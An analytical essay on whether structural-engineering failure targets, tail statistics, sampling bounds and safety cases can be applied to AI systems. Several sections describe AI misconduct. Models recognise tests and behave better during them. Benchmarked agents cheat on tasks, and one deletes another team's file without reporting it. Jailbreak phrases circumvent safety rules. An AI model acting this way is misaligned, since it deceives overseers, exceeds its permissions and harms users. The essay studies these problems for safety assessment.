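
### Copying a target into another field

Köhler warns that because a target is an absolute number, engineers should apply it only to situations sufficiently similar to those it came from. He regards a failure probability as a property of the analysis, not of the structure. Two engineers who make different assumptions can calculate different probabilities for the same beam without either making a mistake.

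The Eurocode's annual target of about 10⁻⁶ for an office therefore makes sense only together with the usual assumptions about loads and materials, the hidden safety margins in the formulas, and the inspections. A regulator who applied the same number to a coding agent would have none of these. Suppose the agent's developer calculates a 10⁻⁶ yearly chance that the model wipes a customer's database by mistake. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance each year that an employee gives the agent the wrong permissions and it wipes the database as a result, the real probability is about 2,000 times the calculated one. Engineers can compare their calculations with a long record of building collapses, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

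The real failure rate can also be worse than the target, as in spaceflight. The former reliability engineer who writes for MIRI gives NASA's limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, while about 1 in 100 crewed launches have failed. The comparison is rough because the record includes older spacecraft.

The cost calculation transfers to AI better than the number does, but leaving out causes of failure can still distort it. A backup that the agent can't reach protects the database from both the model's mistakes and the employee's. If the developer counts only the model's mistakes, it will undervalue the backup and may spend the money on more safety training instead. Köhler's argument holds for causes that the precaution doesn't affect, but many of the best precautions for AI affect several causes at once.

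### The shape of the tail

Very small probabilities also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose a structure's strength is known exactly, and the largest load of each year averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The table compares three shapes with that average and standard deviation. Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for yearly extremes such as the strongest wind.

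| Shape | Chance of a load above 140 | Chance of a load above 195 | Strength needed for 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 195 |
| Lognormal | 3.6% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 251 |
| Gumbel | 4.2% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 306 |

Fifty years of measurements would include about one or two loads above 140 under any of the three distributions, so they could hardly show which one is right. Yet a structure with a strength of 195 meets a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶ if the loads are normally distributed, and exceeds it by a factor of more than a thousand if they follow the Gumbel distribution.

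Small omissions can have a similar effect. Thoft-Christensen describes an assessment that put the annual failure probability of a vessel in the nuclear industry at 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. When the analysts included some smaller details, the result rose to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times as high. Proske suspects that the relative errors in such calculations grow as the probabilities become very small.

Engineers can limit the problem by agreeing on the distributions in advance. The JCSS code gives guidance on targets and on how to model loads and materials, so its users at least make similar assumptions. No such agreement exists for AI. A tester could score 10,000 answers from a medical assistant by how harmful they are and fit a curve to the scores, but there is no accepted theory for choosing a curve that would predict the one answer in a billion that kills someone.

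### Behaviour that nobody has fully specified

A limit state requires criteria for what counts as failure. A bridge fails if it falls down, or if it sways more than a certain amount under a given wind and traffic load. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that very capable AI would have no equivalent criteria. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and other devices that had to work the first time.

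Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AI that invents new businesses would be valuable because its work would be new, which is also why nobody could specify that work in advance. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has taken the opposite view and called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out the required behaviour and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

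The best reply to Byrnes is that developers only need to specify what the AI must not do. One commenter on his essay recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies industrial accidents. These methods start from the unwanted outcomes and look for states in which something outside the system's control could cause them. If lightning must never strike a device, leaving it outdoors in a thunderstorm already counts as a failure. For a coding agent, the failure could be having permission to delete both a database and its backups, even if the agent never uses that permission.

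Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a rule such as "don't break the law". A clever AI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and if it follows their spirit, a long list adds nothing to "Don't do bad things". This objection is serious for an AI that runs a company, because people could argue for years about whether a business practice was harmful. It is much weaker for the coding agent, because an engineer can check its permissions without interpreting anything.

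### Conditions that nobody has tested

Thoft-Christensen's examples of gross errors include turning a home into a public library without checking the structure. Every day, people put AI models to new uses without a similar check.

Byrnes's main concern is that a system's eventual use will differ from its test. A commenter suggests aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single language model response. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, when people will eventually drive it fast in the cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which means coping when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much better at reliability than at robustness.

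Proceeding gradually doesn't necessarily show whether the final step is safe. Byrnes points out that if a large nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield doesn't make the large one safe. Similarly, a company could test thousands of AI agents in a closed environment and still not know what they would do with a real chance to seize power.

Engineers can sometimes build a system that works in conditions they couldn't test, if they understand it deeply enough. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there beforehand, but it worked the first time. In this kind of engineering, engineers use a model of the device to predict what each test should measure, and a mismatch means they have overlooked something, even if the device passes the test. Byrnes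 thinks that AGI will need the same practices as a bare minimum, and that nobody is close to being able to apply them. He therefore argues that high-reliability engineering doesn't transfer to very capable AI yet, and that people should not build such AI and hope for the best.

For narrower systems, the operator can restrict the model to conditions in which it has been tested. The water company could let the model adjust the pumps only while the sensor readings stay within the tested range, and hand control to a person when they don't. This works as long as the company controls the inputs and accepts that the model will sometimes be unavailable. Byrnes expects strong economic pressure against such limits, because an AI that can work anywhere without supervision would be worth far more.

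### Inputs chosen by an attacker

People search for a model's weaknesses, whereas wind hits a building regardless of which column is weakest. Suppose that a certain odd phrase makes a model stop following its safety rules, and that an ordinary request has a 1 in a trillion chance of containing it. At a billion requests a day, someone would type it by accident about once every three years. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it in every request, and if it appears on a popular forum, thousands of people may use it the same afternoon. The 1 in a trillion rate would still be correct for ordinary users, but it couldn't be used to forecast how often the model will receive the phrase.

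Byrnes notes that, despite years of work, nobody has made a language model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A regulator applying a failure probability to jailbreaks has to decide which attackers it covers.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the designers of a nuclear power plant define the worst events it must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. A "design basis threat" similarly defines the attackers it must withstand. An AI developer might assume an attacker with a month, $10,000 and publicly available tools, and set a limit on that attacker's chance of success.

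This makes the target meaningful, but the result still holds only for the assumed attacker. The yearly risk also depends on how many people try, and more will try if the defences are weak or the reward is large. The assumption would also need frequent revision, since next year's attacker may have much better tools for the same $10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list enough of the threats to an AI system for the method to give adequate coverage.

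### Models that recognise a test

System cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, now mention signs that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the next version recognises 99%, the measured rate will drop to 1 in 100,000, and the model will seem ten times safer although nothing has changed for its users. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not correct this bias.

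A contractor who pours better concrete on inspection days causes the same problem, and inspectors respond with unannounced visits. Similarly, AI developers can use real tasks as tests, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, or check a sample of its everyday work. Both methods can miss problems. Checking everyday work finds a problem only after the model has had a chance to do harm, and only if a reviewer can see that something went wrong. For the most serious harms, it is safer to add precautions that work even if the model's test results are misleading.

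### Building safety around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers of critical AI should rely on such precautions. They describe how engineers developing a system like an aircraft's autopilot study its environment, write down what the system should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that these requirements cover every hazard. The engineers then specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product meets the requirements. Finally, they set out the argument for its safety in a document called an assurance case.

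According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify the finished system properly. They blame the crashes caused by aircraft systems on requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. They cite the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single sensor might fail. Calculating whether the software met its requirements would not have revealed that problem, just as calculating a beam's strength doesn't reveal that the builder will use the wrong steel.

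Nearly every step is difficult for a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products. The developer doesn't know what those products will be, so it can't study their environment or hazards. It also can't verify the model in the usual way, because nobody understands in detail how the model works. It must rely mostly on testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods give "very low confidence". They also criticise developers for trying to reduce the risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

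They recommend guards, separate and much simpler devices that check what the system does while it is running. A nuclear reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow to check whether the reactor is within safe limits. The limiter on the waterworks' chlorine dose is another guard. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A chlorine dose is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a long conversation about chemistry is helping somebody make a nerve agent.

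Where a simple guard isn't possible, a developer can run a second, independently developed system and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this improves reliability overall, but it is very hard to show by how much, because both systems may fail on the same input. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly suggests that if 99.9% of the advanced AIs in a data centre behave well, they could keep the rest in check, much as unreliable people can form reliable institutions. That would help less if all the AIs were copies with the same flaw.

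Bloomfield and Rushby don't think developers can reach aviation's standards just by doing more of what they do now. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is beyond any individual's experience, and achieving it takes very conservative design and massive investment in assurance. Another commenter, who has worked on large cloud systems, says costs start to climb steeply well before that, after about 99.9% reliability.

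The best safety arguments may not need a small probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. They consider this much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an email assistant with no ability to send messages can't forward confidential files to a stranger, however clever the attacker is and whether or not the model recognises a test. The remaining danger is that somebody sets up the permissions incorrectly, the kind of human error that structural engineers leave to quality assurance.

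## Showing that a target has been met

Structural engineers can put an office building's failure probability at 1 in a million a year without testing a million buildings. They measure how much the strength of steel varies and how heavily people load floors, then use mechanics to calculate the probability from these measurements.

The beam from the first example had a β of 4, or a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000. Forty measurements each of strength and load would typically give β to within about 0.4, and the failure probability to within a factor of about five, provided both strength and load follow the normal distribution. An engineer testing whole beams would have to load about 145,000 of them, with no failures, to show with 99% confidence that β is at least 4.

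This shortcut works because beams behave continuously. A beam that carries 200 units will also carry 199, and it bends further as the load grows, so engineers can learn something about the boundary from measurements well inside the safe range. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software lacks this property because programs fail from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress has grown too large. Nobody knows what it would mean to design a program for twice the expected stress, as an engineer can design a bridge for twice the expected traffic.

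Language models can fail in the same abrupt way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model from OpenAI many versions of a school problem about juggling balls, changing the names and numbers each time. About 82% of the model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, which is not in any sense a heavier load than the other fractions. In one case the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

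To use the engineers' shortcut, an AI developer would need a measurable quantity that changes gradually as the system gets closer to failure. Researchers have tried several candidates, including the model's confidence in wrong answers. Without such a quantity, the developer has to count failures.

### Counting failures

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim with confidence 1 − α that the true rate is no higher than p needs that chance to be at most α. For small p, this gives

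p ≈ ln(1/α) / n

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is 4.6. The last column assumes that each trial takes ten seconds.

| Failure probability to show | Trials without a failure | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 13 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 1,460 years |

A thousand copies working in parallel would finish the last row in about a year and a half. Aircraft makers can't do this, because they would have to build another aircraft for each additional copy. But even parallel testing can't show that a system meets the strictest of the earlier targets. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 460,000 years of its own traffic to show a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per request.

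A model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that exactly meets the target passes only 1% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes 63% of the time. The developer can plan to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 44% more trials.

The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the term "operational profile" for the mix of demands that users make. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first set and 10% resemble the second, the failure rate is about 13%. With those proportions reversed, it is about 41%.

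The test also assumes that somebody can recognise a failure. Suppose that a second model judges the answers and wrongly flags one good answer in a million. In 4.6 billion trials, it would raise 4,600 false alarms, and people would have to check every alarm to find any real failures. If the judge overlooks a whole category of error, the test provides no evidence about that category. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is therefore now whether the simulation and the judge can be trusted.

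The third assumption is that the tests are independent. A million rewordings of one question mostly test that question, so they provide much less evidence than a million different questions. But rewording can't be ignored. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format moved one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

### The limits described in 1993

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied these formulas to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy at that limit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

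A large AI service can accumulate operating hours faster. A billion requests a day at ten seconds each add up to 2.8 million hours a day, so the service would reach ten billion hours in about ten years. But by then the developer would probably have replaced the model many times.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

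Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A count of fixed bugs or patched jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how much safer a system has become.

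Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in about 3 runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour. If the failures are not independent, the probability could be as high as 10⁻² an hour.

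Tests of feasible length can't establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, more than 300 times too low. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

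One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. The same applies when one AI model checks another's work. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 1 question in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one question in a million. If all the errors fall on the hardest 1% of questions, where each model is wrong a tenth of the time, both are wrong on one question in 10,000. The second model still catches nine errors in ten, but a developer who assumed independence would have claimed a failure probability a hundred times too low.

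### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely judge a new structure from tests alone, and Littlewood and Strigini examined how much prior knowledge could help with software. They started with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. It must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

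An observer with prior knowledge can in effect credit the program with some hours before the test begins. In the simplest version of the formula, this credit, b, is added to t₀, the hours of testing without failure. An observer who credits a program with a million hours, then tests it for 1,000 and sees no failure, would give it an even chance of running another 1,001,000 hours before it fails. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the credit, so the observer needs a good reason for giving it.

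A developer's record is one possible reason, but it adds less than it may seem. If all n systems built with a method have met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The targets are also so strict that people seldom know whether earlier systems met them. And the record counts only if the next system closely resembles the earlier ones, but AI developers change their training methods from one model to the next.

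Prior evidence helps more against a specific flaw that testing would reveal. Suppose a developer has good reason to be 90% sure that a new model lacks a flaw that would make it fail on 1 request in 10,000. The model then passes all 46,000 tests it is given. A model with the flaw would have only a 1% chance of doing so, so the probability that this model has the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.1%. The expected failure probability from this flaw is then about 10⁻⁷ per request, while the tests alone would support a bound of only 10⁻⁴.

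If the flaw appeared on only 1 request in 10 million, the same tests would leave its probability at almost 10%. The developer would then need either far more tests or another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that good engineering practice, such as careful design and proofs, is evidence that a program has no faults at all, but doesn't directly support a claim that its failure rate is below a particular number.

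### Levy and Perl's certificate

In the first stage of the certification Levy and Perl propose, a public authority fixes the range of variation the system must tolerate, ε, and the acceptable failure probability, δ. For a camera system, ε might cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. In the second stage, the developer samples inputs within that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. This requires no access to the system's inner workings. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

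The method, called RoMA, resembles the calculation for a beam. Suppose a vision system correctly recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. A tester makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the photograph and records the highest confidence that the system assigns to any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure, the limit is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores are also normally distributed, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 10⁻⁹.

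Unlike a count of failures, the confidence in a wrong answer varies continuously. It corresponds to the load in structural design, and the six standard deviations correspond to β. This test uses a thousand images instead of 4.6 billion, but the reduction comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution. As with yearly loads on a structure, the result depends strongly on the shape of the tail: a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a failure probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than 250,000 times as high.

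RoMA uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores look normally distributed. If they don't, the tester applies a mathematical transformation and checks again. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail even the second check when the alterations are random typing errors. They suggest redefining the alterations, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning, until the scores pass. This may make the calculation valid, but the certificate then no longer covers typing errors, which users will still make.

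Published checks of RoMA cover much higher failure rates. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons, its results were within 1% of an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. In a test with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a model would withstand 94.44% of the alterations, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of about 5%, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁶.

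To cover more than one photograph, an extended version called gRoMA repeats the procedure for a random sample of images and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error caused by sampling. For the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 to be within a margin t of the truth on the unsafe side, with confidence 1 − α, the inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

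With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Even a system that never failed could therefore get an upper bound no lower than 1.5%. To reduce the margin to 10⁻⁹, the tester would need

n = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images. At a billion images a second, the test would take 73 years. This is 500 million times as many samples as the simple count requires at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, so it gains nothing from the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. They also point out that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ in advance. That calculation mainly shows that the developer should choose a different method.

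Their main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. They divide the limit among glare, scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example contains no measurements from a real braking system, and they describe it as a proof of concept. They also compare the failure probability for one image directly with the limit for an hour. If the camera takes ten images a second and each could fail independently, the limit for one image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

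Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. The certificate doesn't cover attackers or inputs outside the agreed range, and random sampling can miss a small region in which the system fails badly. Any significant change to the system requires a new test. The proposal's strength is that if the certificate is wrong, anyone can show it by repeating the test against the published δ and ε. A regulator could keep the test repeatable for a target such as 1 in 1,000 and use the simple count, which doesn't assume a normal distribution.

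### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Ordinary safety tests record only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones of Anthropic, Tong and colleagues measured how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses 999 times may produce a harmful answer on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this happening on any one attempt the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be measured before the model has given a harmful answer, just as the bending of a beam can be measured before the beam breaks.

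The method uses the prompts with the highest probabilities, much as engineers use the strongest gust of each year to estimate a gust that comes once in centuries. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

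Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answer, but the forecast is that somebody among a billion users would find a prompt that produces one almost half the time.

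Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Claude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, but some very large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

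Errors of this size may be acceptable for deciding whether a risk deserves attention. They are less acceptable for showing that a system meets a target, since neighbouring rows of many safety tables differ by a factor of ten. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a factor of a million. They drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

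Structural engineers have their own method for rare events, called subset simulation, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to AI. They wanted to know how often a model produces a uselessly long response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They then generated variations on those prompts, kept the ones that also exceeded 878 tokens, and found that a tenth of these exceeded 1,719. The next limit was 8,118 tokens. Of the prompts that passed it, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying the steps gives

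0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴

The whole procedure took 3,700 responses. Simple sampling with that many would have found about one response of that length, too few for a useful estimate. In four cases where simple sampling was also practical, the two methods agreed.

However, the researchers estimated this probability on artificial prompts, which they built from the vocabulary of a smaller model. When they used a different model to build the prompts, the estimates changed by up to a factor of a hundred. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates in real use. They add that OpenAI estimates such rates directly, from prompts that resemble real conversations, but that this approach loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

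Kim and colleagues reduced the number of tests in another way. Their program learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects for the extra tests when it calculates the overall failure rate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also revealed differences that ordinary scores don't show. For example, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one type of problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

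The program has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. School mathematics is also unusually easy for this approach, because researchers can list every version of a problem and know the right answer. Subset simulation likewise worked for long responses because length increases gradually, but it is much less clear how to measure a coding agent's progress towards deleting a database.

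### Cheating rates beside the targets

Some of the best-known current measurements come from the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

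OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. The table lists these figures with other measurements and two of the engineering targets.

| Figure | Probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | test run |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 × 10⁻³ | test run |
| Response of 20,000 tokens or more, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | artificial prompt |
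| JCSS target for an ordinary office | 10⁻⁵ | year |
| Aviation limit for a catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ | flight hour |

The enormous gap between the top and bottom of the table doesn't measure how far AI falls short of aviation, because the units differ and most cheating does far less harm than a plane crash. The 0.8% figure is also not the cheating rate a customer should expect.

Gray Swan chose scenarios that might lead an agent to cheat, and its score is the average of the cheating rates in 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If situations like that one make up a tenth of a customer's tasks, the agent would cheat in 2% of tasks. If they make up 1 in 10,000, it would cheat in 2 in 100,000. To get a deployment rate, somebody would have to find out how often each situation arises in the customer's work,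 multiply each scenario's cheating rate by that frequency, and add the results.

Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that decide whether a product is acceptable. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the most difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner tries to see normal driving. Gray Swan's scenarios are closer to tests that look for faults, and a high failure rate in them can be useful because it shows developers what to fix.

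The measured failure rate also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking exercises. Their cheating rate was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% when the instructions threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more when warned. Earlier audits of similar exercises found cheating in only 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in deployment.

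The scores are still useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same scenarios. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems reasonable, and a company choosing an agent for its live systems would be foolish to ignore a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. But nobody has shown that an agent with a tenth of the cheating rate causes a tenth of the serious accidents.

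### Safety cases

No single test can show that a system meets a very strict target, so developers in the nuclear and aviation industries combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, or assurance case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They note that such arguments are harder to maintain for AI, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier can change a model without notifying the companies that depend on it.

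Zhao gives an example of a claim that statistics alone could support. A customer service system may handle billing disputes if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious error. About 120 representative conversations without a serious error would be enough to show this. The claim specifies the users, the version of the system, the kind of error and the period for which it is valid, so another tester could check it.

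As targets get stricter, the chance that the safety argument is wrong soon matters more than the failure probability it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts a system's failure probability at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake and the true probability is 10⁻³. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁵, and refining the 10⁻⁹ estimate would not change that. A 1% chance of a serious mistake is hardly pessimistic. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses in support of such claims are "so often wrong" that regulators need a way to allow for the errors.

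British nuclear guidelines dealt with this problem by limiting the reliability that a safety case could claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the lowest failure probability a safety case could assume for safety-critical software was 10⁻⁴ per demand. The rest of the required safety had to come from separate systems. In 2011 they added that they had never themselves proposed a fixed limit for all software, because a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to verify than an air traffic control network.

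Dividing the target among separate systems is probably the closest AI equivalent to measuring steel and loads separately. Suppose the chance that a waterworks' AI model poisons the supply must stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and a mechanical limiter on the chlorine dose fails on 1 demand in 10,000. The model must then order a dangerous dose less than once in ten years on average. To show this with 99% confidence, the company needs 46 years of operation without such an order, which a hundred similar waterworks could collect in less than six months. To show the limiter's failure rate with the same confidence, it needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, which would take a month at one test a minute. Without the limiter, it would need 460,000 years of operation without a dangerous order.

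The multiplication is valid only if the model and the limiter fail independently, so the limiter needs a chlorine sensor of its own.

Dividing the target this way is harder for a model that might help somebody make a nerve agent. A filter that screens the model's answers is the nearest equivalent to the limiter, and the developer can test the model and the filter separately. But an attacker will keep looking for a request that gets past both, so the developer can't multiply the two failure probabilities as the waterworks can.

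## From a target number to a rule that can be checked

Partial factors let structural designers meet a target without calculating a probability, because a committee has already done the calculation. AI governance could divide the work similarly, with specialists estimating the risks and developers following rules that an inspector can check.

### How a committee finds its factors

Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, divides the work into seven steps. The committee first decides which structures the code will cover, then sets the target, and then chooses how many factors the rules will have. Fourth, it lists the typical ways these structures fail, with a probability distribution for every load and strength. Fifth, it agrees on a measure of how far a design misses the target. Sixth, it searches for the factors that bring β closest to the target. Last, it adjusts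 the result to fit engineering judgement and tradition.

Sørensen's example covers 54 design cases: three materials, two kinds of variable load, and nine mixtures of variable load and self-weight. The environmental load, such as wind, has a standard deviation of 40% of its average, and the imposed load, such as furniture, 20%. He fixes the factor for self-weight at 1 for cases where the variable load dominates. These are the best values for the other factors at three different targets:

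| Factor | β = 3.8 | β = 4.3 | β = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental load | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Imposed load | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Steel strength | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Concrete strength | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Timber strength | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

A concrete beam with a self-weight effect of 100 and a wind effect of 100 needs a strength of 1.21 × (100 + 1.39 × 100), or 289, to meet a target of 3.8. To meet a target of 4.8, it needs a strength of 376. This 30% increase in strength reduces the failure probability by a factor of about ninety.

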